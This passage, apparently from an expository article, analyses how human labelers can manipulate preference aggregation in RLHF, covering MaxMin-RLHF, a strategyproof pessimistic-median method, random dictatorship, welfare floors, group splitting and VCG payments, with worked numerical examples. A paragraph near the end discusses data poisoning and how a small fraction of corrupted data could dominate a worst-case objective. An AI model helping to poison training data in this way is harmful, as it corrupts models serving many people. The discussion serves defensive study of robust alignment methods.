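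Rescaling every report to run from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose we add an option C, worth 0 to the first person and 3 to the second. The rescaled scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.625 and 0 for the first person, and 0.5, 1 and 0 for the second, so maximin picks B. Lowering all the scores by the same amount no longer has any effect, but the first person can still get A by reporting B as 3, which lowers B's rescaled score to 0.375.

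### Strategic labelers

In RLHF, people compare responses instead of reporting scores, but they can still distort the estimates of their rewards by answering dishonestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labelers who each compare n fixed pairs of responses. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A dishonest labeler picks a false set of weights and answers as someone with those weights would. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain from such a lie, whatever the other labelers do.

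They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, isn't strategyproof. In their example, response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). The first labeler's true weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (1/2, 1/2).

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeler | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| First labeler, pretending to have weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |

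With honest answers, maximin picks a. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, a's minimum falls to 0, maximin picks b, and the first labeler gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. The proof does not account for mixtures of the two responses. A model that can randomize would choose b with probability 4/7, which still benefits the liar. The liar could get b every time by pretending to have weights (1/2, −1/2).

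The same lie works against pessimistic social welfare, a method that maximizes average reward using cautious estimates. Suppose the second labeler's weights are (0, 1). With honest answers, a's average reward is 1/2 and b's is 3/8. The lie lowers a's average to 1/4, so the method picks b. Both proofs assume enough data to learn the reported weights exactly, and the proof for MaxMin-RLHF omits the KL penalty.

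Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can reduce average welfare almost to zero, but only for pessimistic social welfare. The liar claims to care as much as the method allows about a feature that matters to no one. Each honest labeler's stake is only 1/(k − 1) of that limit, so the one false report outweighs all the honest stakes combined. If the honest labelers all cared as much as the limit allows, one liar among 1,000 could not do this. Under maximin, large stakes don't protect the others. In the example where one person gains 0.1, the other 999 each lose 9 points on a 10-point scale.

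### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that any strategyproof method can do very badly. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if nobody can manipulate a deterministic voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, one voter must be a dictator. If a rule uses chance and nobody can manipulate it, it must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

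Suppose each of 100 labelers has a different favorite response, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise response is worth 0.99 to everyone. If one labeler is a dictator, that labeler's favorite is chosen, and average welfare is about 0.01 instead of 0.99. With k labelers, a strategyproof method may therefore achieve only about 1/k of the best average welfare, however much data it has.

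The theorem is about the average, but the example also applies to maximin. The worst-off labeler can't get more than the average, and the compromise would give that labeler 0.99, so a strategyproof method may also achieve only about 1/k of the best possible minimum.

### The pessimistic median

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about which policies are possible. Their method, the pessimistic median, has three steps:

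1. Form a confidence set for each labeler's feature weights, as Zhu and colleagues do for a single list of weights.
2. Pick one list of weights from each set and take the median for each feature, then repeat this for every possible combination of lists.
3. Choose the policy with the highest value under the worst of these medians.

The method applies maximin to errors in the estimates and uses the median to settle disagreements between people. If five labelers give formality weights of −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the labeler who gave 4 claims 100 instead. A labeler who dislikes formality can move the median only by pretending to like formality, which would raise the median.

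The added assumption is that the AI can set each feature independently of the others. The best policy then raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if negative. Each feature becomes a separate choice between two options, so a majority can decide it without giving anyone a reason to lie. Real features may conflict, as when a response can't be both very short and very thorough. The guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

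If the method knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a best strategy for everyone. With limited data, a labeler's gain from lying is, with high probability, at most proportional to

κ √(d/n)

apart from logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The factor κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons cover some possible policies poorly. Most guarantees for RLHF need good data only about the best policy, but here a lie could lead to any policy, so the data have to cover them all.

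The guarantee for average welfare is a shortfall of order

√(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The second term grows with the number of labelers, so doubling k means each labeler has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same. These guarantees also extend to MDPs.

The first term requires the median of the labelers' weights to approach their average as more people take part. This happens when the weights are spread symmetrically, but it can fail when they are skewed. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −10. The median stays at 1 however many labelers there are, although the average is −3.4. The method then raises the feature as far as it can, which greatly harms the 40%. Maximin would leave the feature at a neutral level, where neither group gains or loses. So the claim that the method approaches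 the best average welfare fails in cases like this, where a minority has the most at stake.

### Voting on one question at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask how to combine preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They summarize a model's behavior with an "impact vector". Each person's welfare is linear in this vector, much as total reward is linear in an occupancy measure.

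They assume every query is a choice between two responses. People vote on each query, and more votes for a response never make the model less likely to give it. Any such rule is strategyproof, because a vote can only help the response it supports and nobody can give their preference more weight than one vote. In one version, random dictatorship, the model answers each query as a randomly chosen person would. Developers can usually replace this lottery with a single model whose random responses give everyone the same expected welfare.

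Random dictatorship can produce much lower average welfare than the best possible, and the loss falls on people with intense preferences. If 99 people slightly prefer a response that would be terrible for the hundredth, the model gives that response 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible average welfare.

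The results also show when ordinary RLHF rewards exaggeration. A labeler with a mild preference for one response would honestly choose it only somewhat more often than the alternative, but gains influence by always choosing it. If all labelers already choose their preferred response every time, they can't exaggerate further, and pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof under the paper's assumptions.

A designer can also maximize average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum level, or floor. In tests with 2,387 annotators of language model responses, ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and the utilitarian optimum each left some people worse off than a random choice of response would have. Floors limited this harm but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose floors were hard to satisfy.

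Floors need not be strategyproof, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that they are. Suppose most people want "yes" on two equally important questions. Kim loses 1 from a "yes" on the first and gains 3 from a "yes" on the second, so answering "yes" to both leaves her better off than answering at random. If she hides her interest in the second question, answering "yes" to both appears to harm her. To keep her from falling below the floor, the model has to answer the first question at random, and she still gets the "yes" she wants on the second.

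### Who controls the set

People can also manipulate a worst-case target by changing which objectives are in the set. Submitting the same objective several times has no effect on maximin, but splitting a mixed group can change the result. Suppose a group has 70 members who value option A at 8 and option B at 5, and 30 who value A at 2 and B at 5. The group's average is 6.2 for A and 5 for B. If another group scores A at 7 and B at 6, maximin picks A. If the 30 become a separate group, A's minimum falls to 2 and maximin picks B.

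This may be what fairness requires, since A really is bad for the 30. But a faction could organize in the same way to block something it merely dislikes. Splitting would not affect an average over all the people, but it would help the faction under an average that gave each group equal weight. An and Du treat as an open problem how to protect minorities without making models of particular subgroups easier to manipulate.

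MaxMin-RLHF uses a fixed number of groups, so coordinated accounts with extreme preferences could take up one of them, which might force two genuine groups to share a reward model. Even a small number of accounts could do this if their preferences differed enough from everyone else's.

If someone could paralyze a reduced-impact AI by adding the negative of another objective, others may offer concessions to keep it out, so that person might not need to submit it. Someone could also sincerely come to hold an extreme objective. A strategyproof method doesn't protect against this, because it only removes the benefit of lying about preferences people already have.

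The designers who decide what to admit also have power. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, and that ordinary RLHF already does something similar through the choice of labelers.

### Evidence of manipulation

The evidence for these problems is mostly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labelers can benefit from lying, Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on preferences they assume are honest, and An and Du discuss incentives. None documents a labeler who changed a deployed model by exploiting a worst-case target. This lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because successful lies would look like sincere preferences.

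Labels can also be unreliable for other reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets were systematically biased in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that anyone was lying, but it does show that the majority judgment can depend on which annotators are included.

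Developers can also test a method by searching for profitable lies. An and Du describe voting rules that researchers trained against simulated attackers who alter votes. But in related work on auctions, a weak search can miss the most profitable lie and make a manipulable method look safe.

Data poisoning is a broader threat in which an attacker corrupts training data for any purpose, including sabotage. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite defenses that assume the attacker controls only a small fraction of the data. That assumption is less reassuring when the target is the minimum over groups, because a small fraction of the data may be enough to form the worst-off group.

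### Medians, trimming and tail averages

Suppose 100 people are choosing between policies P and Q. Most score P at 8 and Q at 6, but a few report 0 for P and 6 for Q.

| Rule | 1 person reports 0 for P | 10 people report 0 for P |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Q | Q |
| Minimum after dropping the lowest 5% | P | Q |
| Average of the lowest 20% (CVaR) | P | Q |
| Average | P | P |
| Median | P | P |

The median resists all these reports but ignores the ten people even if they are honest. Trimming stops one liar and still protects a minority of ten, but it would not protect a minority of five. The tail average is more gradual, since each additional objector lowers P's score a little. It selects Q when more than five people report 0, whether they are honest or have agreed to lie.

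No rule that uses only these reports can separate the two cases. The designer has to decide how small a group should be able to block a policy. CVaR seems the best compromise because it limits a single person's influence but still gives a sizable minority a lot.

### Membership rules and payments

Designers could verify identities, set a minimum group size, or fix the list of groups before anyone knows which policies are under consideration. Identity checks place little burden on honest minorities, except for people who can't safely identify themselves. A minimum size excludes very small groups, and a fixed list excludes groups that nobody thought of.

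Filtering by the quality of people's answers is riskier. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using performance gaps between models to filter and weight feedback from unvetted users. This may catch careless answers, but it could also reduce the influence of people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that encourage truthful reporting, including one by Hao and Duan that adjusts labelers' weights over time to favor the most accurate. Accuracy is a sensible standard for factual questions, but when people disagree about values, such a method could treat the minority as inaccurate.

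Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which charge people for the losses their reports impose on others. In the first example, the second person could lie to make a system that maximizes the average choose B instead of A. They would gain 1 and the first person would lose 3, so a charge of 3 would make the lie unprofitable. But someone with little money may be unable to pay for an outcome they badly need, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

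The survey also covers peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays for agreement, so an honest person with unusual views would expect to earn less than someone who copies the majority.

VCG payments make maximizing a sum strategyproof, but no system of payments can do the same for maximin in general. Suppose the second person still scores A at 4 and B at 5. If the first person's true values are 6 for A and 3 for B, maximin picks A. If they are 10 and 5, it picks B. The extra charge for getting A instead of B can't depend on the first person's own report, or that person would use the cheapest report that leads to A. In the first case, the extra charge must be at most 3, or the person would lie to get B. In the second, it must be at least 5, or the person would lie to get A.
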